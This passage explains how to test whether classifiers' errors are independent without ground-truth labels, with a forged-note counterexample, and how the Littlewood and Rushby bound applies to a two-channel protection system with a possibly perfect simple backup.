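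Labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to detect dependence from the experts' answers alone. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) starts with three classifiers that each answer yes or no. If their errors are independent within each class, the frequencies of the eight possible answer patterns determine how common each true answer is and how accurate each classifier is on it. There are two solutions, with "yes" and "no" exchanged, and the user has to know which is plausible, for example because the classifiers beat chance.

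The equations also provide a test for dependent errors. The true share of "yes" inputs in a sample must be a ratio of whole numbers, so if the solution contains a square root that can't be simplified to such a ratio, the errors can't be independent. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limited practical use, because almost every real sample has some small correlation, which the test would detect without showing its size.

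They therefore propose using four classifiers and solving the equations for each of the four possible trios. If the four solutions disagree, the errors are dependent. They conjecture that if the solutions agree, all correlations between two or three classifiers' errors are zero, and they report supporting experiments.

This conjecture needs a further condition, because some inputs can mislead all the experts. Suppose half of all notes are forged, and four cashiers err independently on each note. On seven eighths of the genuine notes and seven eighths of the forged ones, each cashier errs 10% of the time. On the rest, each errs 90% of the time. A misleading genuine note then produces the same votes as an ordinary forged one, and vice versa. Every pattern of votes is exactly as frequent as it would be if the cashiers had independent error rates of 10% on all notes, so all four trios of cashiers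 would yield that same estimate. But each cashier is wrong on 20% of notes, and their errors correlate at 0.44.

No test that uses only the votes could detect this, however many cashiers took part. Disagreement between trios is evidence of dependence, but agreement supports independence only if we have another reason to believe that misleading inputs are rare. A modest set of labelled inputs would be enough to check these cashiers' error rate, since 20% is easy to distinguish from 10%.

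### A channel that may be perfect

In one special case, engineers can multiply two probabilities without showing that failures are independent. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a protection system in which either of two channels can shut down a plant. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it would never fail to shut the plant down when necessary. The idea came from Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, which has a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup.

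Let pA be the probability that channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that channel B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Even so,

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

For two ordinary channels, the formula would have to include the covariance of their difficulties, because a failure of A suggests that the demand is hard for B too. Here the second event is that channel B is imperfect, which does not depend on the demand. So if pA and pB are known, a failure of A on one demand does not change the probability that B is imperfect.

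Assessors don't know pA and pB exactly, and their doubts about the two can be linked. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood what the plant requires, and B's developers may have made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults common to both channels, which gives a limit of about C + pA × pB, using the assessors' estimates of pA and pB. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible, cautious value for C. If A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, pA × pB is one in a million and the limit is 11 in a million, nearly all of it from C.

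Random testing can support a failure rate for A as low as about 1 in 10,000, provided the tests match real use and the testers can tell which outputs are correct. The case for B depends mainly on analysis and proof, and a single fault found in B refutes it. If B is known to make mistakes, pB is 1, and the limit is no better than the failure rate of A alone. The argument therefore doesn't help with two ordinary classifiers or two doctors.
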